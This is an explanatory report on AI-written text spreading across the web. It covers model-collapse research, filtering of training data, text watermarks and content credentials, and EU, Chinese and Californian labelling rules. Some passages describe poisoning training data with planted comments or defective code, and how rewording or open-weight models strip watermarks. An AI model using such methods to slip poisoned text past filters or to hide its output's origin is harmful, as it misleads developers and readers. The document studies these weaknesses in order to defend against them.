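| Rounds | Replace, same amount of data | Replace, growing amount of data | Accumulate |
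|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit on rounds | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.64 |

Small language models behaved similarly. The researchers trained them on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new set of the same size. Replacing the old stories with the new ones made later models worse at predicting the original stories, while adding the new stories to the old ones left later models as good or slightly better. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when machine text is added to human text.

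The results for images were less reassuring. For models that generate faces, the error still rose as data accumulated, though much more slowly. The faces kept broad differences such as gender but seemed to lose details such as glasses. A model can therefore avoid collapse by the researchers' definition and still lose some less common features.

### Why researchers still disagree

Accumulation is only a partial answer, because developers may not be able to train on everything that has ever been online. In experiments, a model's error seems to stabilise if it trains on a fixed-size sample of the growing data, but Schaeffer's team knew of no proof that it always does. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even if the human share of the data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs artificial cases that break these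 assumptions, in which collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly.

Some theoretical results are much more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Such proofs use simplified models, though, and a related experiment with 1% synthetic data trained a small version of GPT-2 on children's stories. *The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, 2026) reports newer research suggesting that even tiny amounts of human data may prevent collapse.

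Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer's team found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because they counted any increase in error, but Gerstgrasser's team disagreed because they counted only errors that keep growing. A lasting doubling of error would be a serious problem for a developer under either definition.

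Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic collapse is unlikely, because developers keep their old data, collect more of it and get better at filtering it. They expect models to lose some rare knowledge, but say it is unclear how much or how quickly. Their reading of the evidence is reasonable but not independent, since Schaeffer and Koyejo also worked on the accumulation study.

### When synthetic data helps

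The largest of these experiments on ordinary web text is more encouraging. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models on Common Crawl pages, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. To make the synthetic text, a model either rewrote web pages in clear, encyclopedia-like English or wrote new textbook chapters on topics taken from the web. They then measured how well each of the 1,000-plus models predicted a varied set of real English texts.

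| Synthetic text | Used alone | One third of the mixture | Two thirds of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten web pages | No better than web text | Better than web text | Better than web text |
| New textbook chapters | Clearly worse than web text | Better than web text after about 20 billion tokens | Worse than web text |

With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of rewritten text was about 30%. Using a more powerful model to write the text didn't necessarily help. Text from a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) was more useful than text from one with 3 billion, but text from a model with 70 billion was no better than text from the 8-billion model.

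The comparison may overstate the benefit of rewriting, because the researchers hadn't filtered the Common Crawl text for quality. Rewriting tidies up messy pages, so a good filter might have achieved part of the same gain. The largest models also had only 3 billion parameters. The study covers just one generation, so it can't show what happens if later models train on text from models that were themselves trained this way.

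Rewritten pages probably did better than textbooks because rewriting keeps most of a page's facts. If a model rewrites the Calderwick Courier's report on the Mill Lane pool, the facts about the pool stay in the training data. A model that writes from memory can use only what it has already learned, and it will tend to leave out rare subjects, as in the die example. Kang and colleagues say that the textbook results, unlike those for rewritten pages, resemble the predictions of model collapse.

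A developer who commissions synthetic text chooses the source pages, the instructions and the text's share of the final training mixture. They can keep the originals and discard the synthetic text if it doesn't help. A developer who scrapes a content farm's pages doesn't know which model wrote them, what sources it used, or how many other sites carry the same material. The farm's owner chose the subjects to attract visitors and may never have checked the facts. A thousand spun versions of one article add very little to what a model learns from the original, even though each is also a rewritten web page.

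Developers have made opposite choices about training on synthetic data. The Korean model A.X K2 was trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, including synthetic text, web pages, books and code, according to its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). *It's All Training* (2026) goes further and proposes a fully synthetic recipe. Microsoft (2026) chose not to use synthetic data in the first stage of training its model MAI-Thinking-1, and describes the 30 trillion tokens in that stage as human-generated.

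*MAI-Thinking-1*, a blog post about Microsoft's report, adds that the company detects and removes AI-generated content from the sources it collects. These sources include Common Crawl, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data*. Detectors miss some AI text, so "human-generated" probably describes Microsoft's aim better than the data itself. Microsoft's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* shows that the company does use synthetic data in later stages of training.

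### How developers clean web text

Developers clean Common Crawl's data before training on it. FineWeb, a public training set of 15 trillion tokens, draws on 96 Common Crawl snapshots. To build such a set, developers usually extract the main text, keep the languages they want, and use simple rules to filter out things like very repetitive text. They also remove duplicates, often with MinHash, and may use a classifier to score the quality of what remains.

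Removing more duplicates doesn't always improve the data. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that when FineWeb's creators removed duplicates across all the snapshots instead of within each one, the text they kept was worse than the text they removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. A good page often stays online for years and so appears in many snapshots, while a junk page may appear only once. Even thorough deduplication would miss most pages that a language model has reworded.

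Quality classifiers may favour AI writing. They learn from examples of good and ordinary text, and the choice of good examples affects what gets through. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the classifier for DCLM, a widely used training set, learned from two kinds of good example: instructions and answers written by language models, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The ordinary examples were general web text. This training could lead the classifier to score text higher if it reads like a chatbot's answer.

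FineWeb-Edu, a selection of FineWeb's most educational pages, has a different weakness. According to *SmolLM2* (2025), its classifier learned from scores that Llama 3 gave to web pages. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score from an educational classifier enough to get it into the training data. A content farm could benefit from this unintentionally, because a model can easily write in that style.

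A developer can also use only pages collected before ChatGPT's release. This is more reliable than a detector, because Common Crawl records when it fetched each page and a site owner can't backdate that record. But the developer then needs other sources to teach the model about later events, and will need more fresh text as the old pages go out of date.

### Do AI-written pages get through?

The available measurements cover unusual kinds of page. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied tools that website owners use against AI crawlers, including Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of junk pages. In a test on archived maze pages, 3.0% passed a reconstruction of FineWeb's filters. Common Crawl collected 53 of these pages in the period FineWeb covers, and the researchers found one in the published training set, about as many as expected at a 3.0% pass rate.

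Faulty computer code got past filters much more easily. The same study looked at Poison Fountain, a tool that feeds defective code to crawlers. Filters from StarCoder2, a project that trains models to write code, let through 93.6% of Poison Fountain's output, even though an audit found defects in 66.5% of the samples. The filters check for surface signs of poor quality, and defective code can look normal. Fluent articles with wrong facts may get through for the same reason.

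*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether someone could plant claims in training data by posting comments on other people's websites. Its filters resembled those used for Dolma 3, a public training set. Simple rules kept 28.8% of the pages carrying the comments, language checks kept 40.4% of those, and quality filters kept 47.1% of the remainder. Multiplying the three rates shows that 5.5% of the pages passed all three stages. Removing duplicates did not change this figure.

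Neither study reports how often filters keep ordinary AI-written articles compared with human-written ones, which is the most important figure here. Visokay's team estimated that 23.6% of reasonably long web pages contained AI text by August 2026. Those pages would make up 38% of the pages in the training set if filters kept them twice as often as other pages, and 13% if filters kept them half as often. Researchers could settle this by running the same filters on a large sample of recent pages and comparing the pages they keep with the pages they remove.

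Filtering still seems worthwhile for now. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) predicts that unfiltered Common Crawl text would produce better models than the filtered versions it tested, but only with an enormous amount of computing, up to about 10³⁰ calculations. The prediction is based on pages collected before 2023, which contain little AI-generated text, so it may not hold for today's web.

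### Have released models been harmed?

Models have kept improving as AI text has spread across the web, which is strong evidence against severe collapse. It is much weaker evidence against a small loss, because developers have also used more computing power and better training methods, and the resulting gains could hide it. Test scores might not show the loss of rare knowledge either, since most test questions are about things that many pages cover.

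A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models on recent web pages, one with the AI-written pages included and the other with human-written pages in their place. AI companies could afford to do this at a modest scale, but no such comparison seems to be public. Microsoft may have decided to remove AI text because of private test results or out of caution, so its decision doesn't show that the text did harm.

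Training on this text probably affects a model's style. Visokay and colleagues point out that as AI text spreads, earlier models increasingly shape the conventions and style of later ones. A model can pick up phrases that another company's model overuses, although developers can correct some habits in later training. The evidence on whether it reduces variety is mixed. Kang and colleagues found that synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words than Common Crawl, but Wright's team found that newer models usually gave more varied answers than older ones.

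Smaller languages could suffer first. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that machine text can easily overwhelm the small amount of human writing available in them. Filters may also mistake uncommon but genuine language for poor text and remove it. This is a position paper and doesn't measure the effect, but many of these languages already have large amounts of machine translation online. Losing even a few human pages matters in a language that has only 5,000, while an English model can lose a few million without much effect.

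Planted claims can harm a model without repeated training. If Common Crawl collected 1,000 pages with comments about an invented product and 5.5% of them survived, about 55 would end up in the training data. Whether the model then repeated the claim would probably depend on what else was in that data. On a subject that thousands of other pages cover, 55 pages might make little difference, but they could be the model's only source on the invented product.

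## Would provenance labels or better filters help?

An agent that reads the open web can't yet rely on labels or watermarks. Most pages have neither, content farms have little reason to add them, and no single tool detects every company's watermark. A watermark could help a company recognise text from its own models. Filters that group copies address the harm from copies more directly, but in real news coverage they miss most of the articles that share a source.

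The main kinds of label differ in who has to add them and how easily they disappear:

| Label | Who must act | Do they have a reason to? | Does it survive copying and rewording? | What a missing label suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the wording | AI companies | Yes, EU law requires it | Survives copying, but rewording weakens or removes it | Very little |
| Signed record of origin | Publishers and software makers | Some, because they want credit | Only if the copier keeps it and changes nothing | Almost nothing |
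| Visible AI label | Site owners | Some, where the law applies | No, a copier can leave it out | Very little |
| AI tag in the page's code | Site owners | Hardly any | No | Nothing |

### How a text watermark works

A language model often has several acceptable next words and picks one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A watermark replaces the random choice with one calculated from a secret key and the few words before it. A reader can't see the difference, but someone with the key can check whether a text matches the key's choices more often than chance would explain.

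The best-known system is Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Google uses SynthID on most of its AI-generated text, according to Information Age, and Claude's watermark is a version of it. SynthID-Text chooses each token in a small knockout tournament:

1. The model draws several candidates using its normal probabilities, so a likely word can come up more than once.
2. A hash function combines the key, the four preceding tokens and each candidate, and gives the candidate a 0 or a 1.
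3. The candidates meet in pairs. A 1 beats a 0, and a random draw settles ties.
4. The winners meet in further rounds, with new 0s and 1s each time, until one token is left.

The detector recalculates the 0s and 1s for the tokens in a finished text and averages them. Text from a person or another company's model should average about 0.5. With one round and two candidates, watermarked text should average:

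expected average = 0.5 + 0.25 × (1 − Σ pᵢ²)

Here pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, the expected average is 0.625. If only one word fits, as after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the average stays at 0.5 and the watermark adds no evidence. Factual passages and code therefore carry a weaker mark than essays.

The detector then tests whether the average is too high to be chance:

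z = 2√T × (average − 0.5)

T is the number of tokens. Suppose a watermarked text averages 0.60 before editing. The table gives the probability that unmarked text of the same length would score at least as high as the edited or unedited text.

| Length | Unedited | One token in ten changed | One token in five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 0.2% | 5% | 18% |
| 400 tokens | 0.003% | 0.9% | 10% |
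| 1,000 tokens | Below one in a billion | 0.009% | 2% |

The real detector needs less text because it combines many rounds, but the pattern is the same. Another important advantage of a watermark over a detector such as Pangram is that the company can calculate the false positive rate in advance, because the 0s and 1s in unmarked text are effectively random whatever its style.

Editing a small share of the tokens can spoil a much larger share of the scores. Each score depends on five tokens, so changing one token can spoil five scores. If someone changes a random share c of the tokens, about (1 − c)⁵ of the scores survive, which is 59% when c is 10% and 33% when c is 20%. Changing every fifth token instead of a random 20% would spoil all the scores.

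### Does the mark survive a paraphrase?

Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove Claude's watermark completely, but a rewrite that replaces every word will. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI also found in its own tests that editing can weaken its watermark.

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) reports an older academic test with more encouraging results for long texts. People paraphrased watermarked writing but kept some of the original phrases, so the detector could still find the mark. It needed about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. The test used a different watermark from SynthID-Text, so that figure may not carry over, and a typical news item about a swimming pool is shorter than 800 tokens.

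Content farms mostly use software to reword text. If the site that spins the Calderwick Courier's report uses Claude, the rewrite will carry Claude's mark even though a reporter gathered the facts. If the site then runs the rewrite through Gemini, Google's mark will replace Claude's. The mark therefore identifies a model that produced the wording, but can't show where the information came from.

A site owner can also avoid the watermark by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The watermark is added during sampling, when the model selects its words (InfoQ, 2026), and whoever runs the model controls that step. Google has released its watermarking code for such models, but a content farm has no reason to use it.

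Companies could instead keep a record of what their models write and search it for similar text. *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense* (Krishna and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 million stored outputs. The search recognised 80% to 97% of paraphrased outputs while wrongly matching 1% of human text. But a company would have to store its users' text, and the search would become harder with billions of outputs a day. The EU's code of practice allows such logs only as an optional extra, with privacy safeguards.

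### Who can check for a watermark?

Anthropic began watermarking text worldwide with models released on or after 2 August 2026, and is adding the watermark to older models. It warns that one of the older models, Sonnet 4.6, may not mark its text reliably when a developer changes certain sampling settings. OpenAI announced in October that it would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU. Developers who use OpenAI's models through its API have to opt in, so a content farm outside the EU that writes its pages through the API will presumably leave the watermark off.

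Each company has its own watermarking key, so Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from ChatGPT. In August Anthropic said it would soon offer a detection API. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* says the company is giving researchers access to detection first, and calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

The EU's code lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts for now, because the results may mislead the public. Its examples include regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, but not search engines or the developers of AI agents. Restricting access also helps security, because a content farm with an open detector could reword each page until the mark disappeared.

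Signatories to the code must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). They could share one detector or add a readable "signpost" to the content that shows which company's detector to use. Either way, an agent wouldn't have to send every page to every company, though it might still need permission to use the detector.

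A company checking pages for its own agent doesn't have to wait for any of this, because it has the key to its own models' text. Druck and Smith found that pages based on a model's own earlier answers influence its next answers unusually strongly. OpenAI could check the pages ChatGPT retrieves for ChatGPT's mark and stop marked pages from crowding out others. But the detector would have to be very good, because a single self-authored page sometimes started a collapse. If two of the ten pages retrieved were self-authored and the detector caught 90% of such pages, at least one would get through 19% of the time.

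The mark also can't distinguish a page based on an assistant's answer from one that a person wrote with a model's help. Anthropic's watermark covers translations, because Claude chooses every word. If an expert wrote from first-hand knowledge in Portuguese and published Claude's English translation, the page would carry the mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that proofreading can trigger it too, although Anthropic says that a few corrections usually leave too little to detect.

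An agent can infer even less when the mark is missing. If a is the AI-written share of pages and m is the share of those with a detectable mark, the AI-written share of unmarked pages is:

a × (1 − m) / (1 − a × m)

If models wrote 24% of pages and 30% of those carried a mark, an unmarked page would still have an 18% chance of being AI-written. If 90% carried a mark, the chance would fall to 3%. A 90% marking rate is a long way off, because most existing AI-written pages are older than the new rules.

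### Signed records of origin

A content credential is a signed record of where a file came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main standard for these records, which camera makers and photo-editing software already use. The software that makes a file calculates a fingerprint of the contents, puts it in a record with details such as the tool used and the time, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can then check the signature and recalculate the fingerprint, which won't match if someone has changed even a comma.

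The signature is much stronger evidence than a watermark, but only while the record stays with an unaltered file. Anyone who copies the file can delete the record or paste the text elsewhere without it. The EU's code tells companies to forbid this in their terms of use, but notes that they can't guarantee compliance.

According to *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026), C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, but adoption was uneven and text was the hardest format to mark. Anthropic attaches credentials to supported files such as PNG and JPEG images, but not to chat text. A PDF can also carry a signed record. The EU's code treats free-form text as unable to carry metadata, so it requires only a watermark for such text. Recent C2PA specifications describe a way to hide the record in plain text as invisible Unicode characters, but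 text-cleaning software can easily remove them.

If web pages did carry credentials, they would be most useful for recognising originals. The Courier could sign its report on the Mill Lane pool, and an agent that found five versions would know which came from the newspaper. Newspapers have a reason to sign, because they want the credit and the visitors. But an agent couldn't treat a missing signature as a reason to distrust the council's own notice, since hardly any councils sign their web pages.

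A valid signature shows who signed a page and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the page is true. A content farm can sign its articles. The new owner of a newspaper could sign AI-written articles in the newspaper's name, and the signatures would be valid.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains two duties that affect web text. Article 50(2) requires companies that provide AI systems to mark text in a way that software can detect. Article 50(4) requires those who publish certain AI-written text to label it visibly. Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the delay didn't apply to the labelling duty.

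The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out how to comply with the Act and says that it adds no further duties. Companies that don't sign have to show regulators that their own methods are adequate. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that signed the section for AI providers. The full list doesn't include xAI or DeepSeek, although the law applies to any company that offers such a system in the EU.

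Under the code published by the European Commission (2026), a company must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. A forum post saying that the Mill Lane pool is closed until further notice would be far too short for this requirement to apply.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) interpret the two duties, and their examples cover much of what content farms do. Rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning need a machine-readable mark, as do summaries, but grammar corrections, minor polishing and translations don't. Anthropic's watermark therefore goes further than the law requires when it covers translations.

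The visible label applies only to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission (2026) gives the example of an AI-written summary of an article about a town council's decision, published on a newspaper's website. The reworded report on the Mill Lane pool would probably need a label too. Ordinary product descriptions and advertisements don't need one unless they make claims about subjects such as health or safety. Text published before 2 August 2026 doesn't need a label either.

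No label is necessary if a person has reviewed the text and a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. Under the guidelines, the review must include fact-checking, and a quick grammar check isn't enough. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that news organisations can rely on their existing editorial procedures. The exemption is sensible for real newspapers, but it also gives content farms an easy excuse not to label their text. The code doesn't require publishers to record each review, so a regulator may struggle to prove that an alleged editor never read an article.

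The fines may also be too small to deter the people who run these sites. For small companies, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is lower. A company that earns €500,000 a year from its sites could pay at most €15,000. Most of the French operators that Manach identified are individuals or very small companies, and those based outside Europe are harder to fine.

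Even a correct label may not reach an agent. The law requires labels that people can see, and the EU offers optional icons for this, but a text extraction program may discard an icon along with the menus. Search engines don't have to pass on the hidden marks, though the guidelines encourage them to preserve the marks and help people identify them.

### China and California

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text as well as images, sound and video. AI services must add visible labels to text that could mislead the public, and hidden labels to the metadata of files they produce. People who post AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms must check for hidden labels and users' declarations, and can label content as suspected AI-generated if they find other signs.

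These measures cover more of the web than the EU's, because they also make platforms responsible. Unlike the EU's, they don't exempt text that an editor has reviewed. But a user can ask an AI service for text without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must then keep a log for at least six months. Plain text copied out of a file also loses its metadata.

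California doesn't require anyone to put provenance data in text. Its AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to offer a free detection tool and put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio. A later law delayed the start date from January to August 2026. From 2027, large platforms, including some search engines, must look for provenance data in the content they distribute.

| Rules | Do they reach ordinary web text? | What happens to edited text? |
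|---|---|---|
| EU, marking by AI companies | Yes, above 200 tokens under the code | Exempts light editing and translation |
| EU, labels by publishers | Only on matters of public interest | Exempts text with real human review and editorial responsibility |
| China's labelling measures | Yes, through AI services, users and platforms | No general exemption for human review |
| California's AI Transparency Act | No | Not relevant, because text is outside the Act |

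### Tags on pages and rules for crawlers

A site could disclose AI use in its code, where an agent would be more likely to find it than in a visible icon. A 2025 draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force describes an "AI-Disclosure" header that a server would send with each page, with values ranging from no AI to fully machine-generated. The proposal is not a standard. Google already requires merchants to identify AI-written titles and descriptions in the data they submit for shopping listings.

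Google can enforce that rule because merchants want to appear in its listings. Site owners on the open web have no comparable reason to disclose AI use. If agents trusted tagged pages less, dishonest owners would leave the tag off and take readers from honest ones. Allaham and Diakopoulos found no disclosure of AI use on the 200 flagged pages they checked, which suggests few owners volunteer it.

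Most of the other signals that people sometimes discuss alongside provenance only state the terms on which a crawler may use a page.

| Signal | What it states | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Disclosure header | Whether the owner says AI wrote the page | Nothing |
| robots.txt and AI training opt-outs | Which uses the owner permits | Nothing about the author |
| Really Simple Licensing (RSL) | Licence terms and prices | Nothing about the author |
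| Cloudflare's pay per crawl | The price of fetching a page | Nothing about the author |
| Web Bot Auth | Which crawler is asking | The crawler's identity |
| HTTPS | Which domain sent the page | The domain, but not the author |
| C2PA credential | Who signed the content | The signer, and that the content is unchanged |

Payment could still improve what agents read by giving reputable publishers a reason to give them access. In the earlier example, blocking by reputable sites raised the misinformation share of the pages a crawler could collect from 20% to 32%. If payment persuaded half of those sites to stop blocking, the share would fall to about 24%. But content farms can charge too, so a price isn't a sign of quality.

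### Filters that need nobody's cooperation

An agent's developer can run an AI detector on every page before adding it to the index. Suppose 328 of 1,000 English pages are AI-written, as Visokay and colleagues estimate. At the error rates they measured on benchmark texts and old web pages, the detector Open Pangram would remove 236 of the AI-written pages and 30 human-written ones. The AI share of the remaining pages would fall from 33% to about 13%, but most of the removed pages might have been harmless.

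Yu and colleagues propose, but did not test, a cheaper "perplexity filter" that flags pages with very fluent text but few references to sources. Results from He and Govindan suggest that checking predictability alone would miss many pages. For several of the latest models, their Binoculars-based classifier missed every test site. A content farm could also get past the check for references by having its model add links.

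Source ratings don't depend on writing style. NewsGuard says it has collected data on more than 35,000 news and information sources, which it licenses to technology companies. The ratings are useful for known outlets but cover a tiny part of the web, and NewsGuard's count of AI content farms is far from complete. A rating can also become outdated when a trusted site changes hands.

Another simple filter is to favour well-linked sites, where Visokay and colleagues found much less AI text. But their best-linked group contains only about one site in 100,000. A filter limited to that group would exclude the Courier and probably the council too, leaving no source for an answer about the pool.

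### Counting sources instead of pages

An agent can group copies without knowing who wrote them. It keeps every page but treats pages with the same origin as one piece of evidence. How well this works depends on how the agent recognises copies. In tests by Metales and colleagues, text matching failed on rewrites by language models. Comparing names, dates, numbers and quotations caught most of them, but only 17% of real news articles that shared a source.

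An agent could combine the two methods, because each finds copies that the other misses. It should still treat the result as a minimum estimate of how much the pages depend on each other. Seventeen per cent is low enough that news stories that seem independent may often share one source.

Yu and colleagues also suggest "provenance graphs", again without testing them. Such a graph could have an arrow from each page to the page it copied or used. The number of independent sources would be roughly the number of pages with no arrow to another page. In the Calderwick case, the scraped page and the rewrite would both lead to the Courier, and the guide would lead to the rewrite, so all four pages would count as one source.

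Copying sites rarely link to the original, so the program has to work out for itself, in most cases, which page copied which. Dates are an obvious clue, and a site owner can't backdate Common Crawl's record of when it fetched a page. But that record shows only that the page existed by then. If the Courier published at 9 a.m. and a copy appeared at noon, a monthly crawl could easily collect the copy first.

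Blocking makes this worse, because reputable news sites bar Common Crawl's crawler far more often than misinformation sites do. If the Courier blocks the crawler and the copying site doesn't, the archive will contain only the copy. An agent that chose the earliest archived page would credit the wrong site. It also needs other clues, such as a named reporter, a fuller quotation than other versions have, or a link to the council's notice.

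The safest approach is to trace the claim to the person or organisation that would know. For the pool, the agent could check the reopening date on the council's website. This takes extra searches, and it doesn't always work because many claims have no official page. No published test seems to measure how often an agent can trace an ordinary web claim to its origin.

### Why not remove all AI-written text?

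The experiment by Yu and colleagues gives a rough idea of what a perfect filter for AI-generated pages would remove. Each question had 10 real pages, 52% of which contained the right answer, and 20 synthetic pages, 67% of which did. Removing every synthetic page would discard about 13 of the 18 or 19 pages with the right answer.

That loss would have mattered little in the experiment, because answers were about as accurate without the synthetic pages as with them. The synthetic pages had only rearranged what the ten real ones contained. An agent with plenty of good originals can probably ignore AI-written pages without losing much.

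Some AI-written pages are the original source, such as a heating contractor's list of its own opening hours or a council notice drafted with a model. If a filter removed them, an agent would have no earlier source to use instead. The filter would also remove translated articles by people with first-hand knowledge.

The same filter would miss some pages that put agents' answers back on the web. Suppose a blogger asks ChatGPT for the best cafés in Calderwick, visits none of them, and writes a list in their own words. The post has no watermark, and a detector should correctly classify it as human-written. EU law probably doesn't require a label, because a person wrote the published text and cafés aren't usually a matter of public interest.

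The post adds no evidence beyond the answer it came from, but an agent has no sure way to tell. It could give more weight to posts with details a visitor would know, such as what they ordered or how long they waited. A content farm can have a model invent those details, so the agent would still need to check them against the café's own page or reviewers with a longer record.
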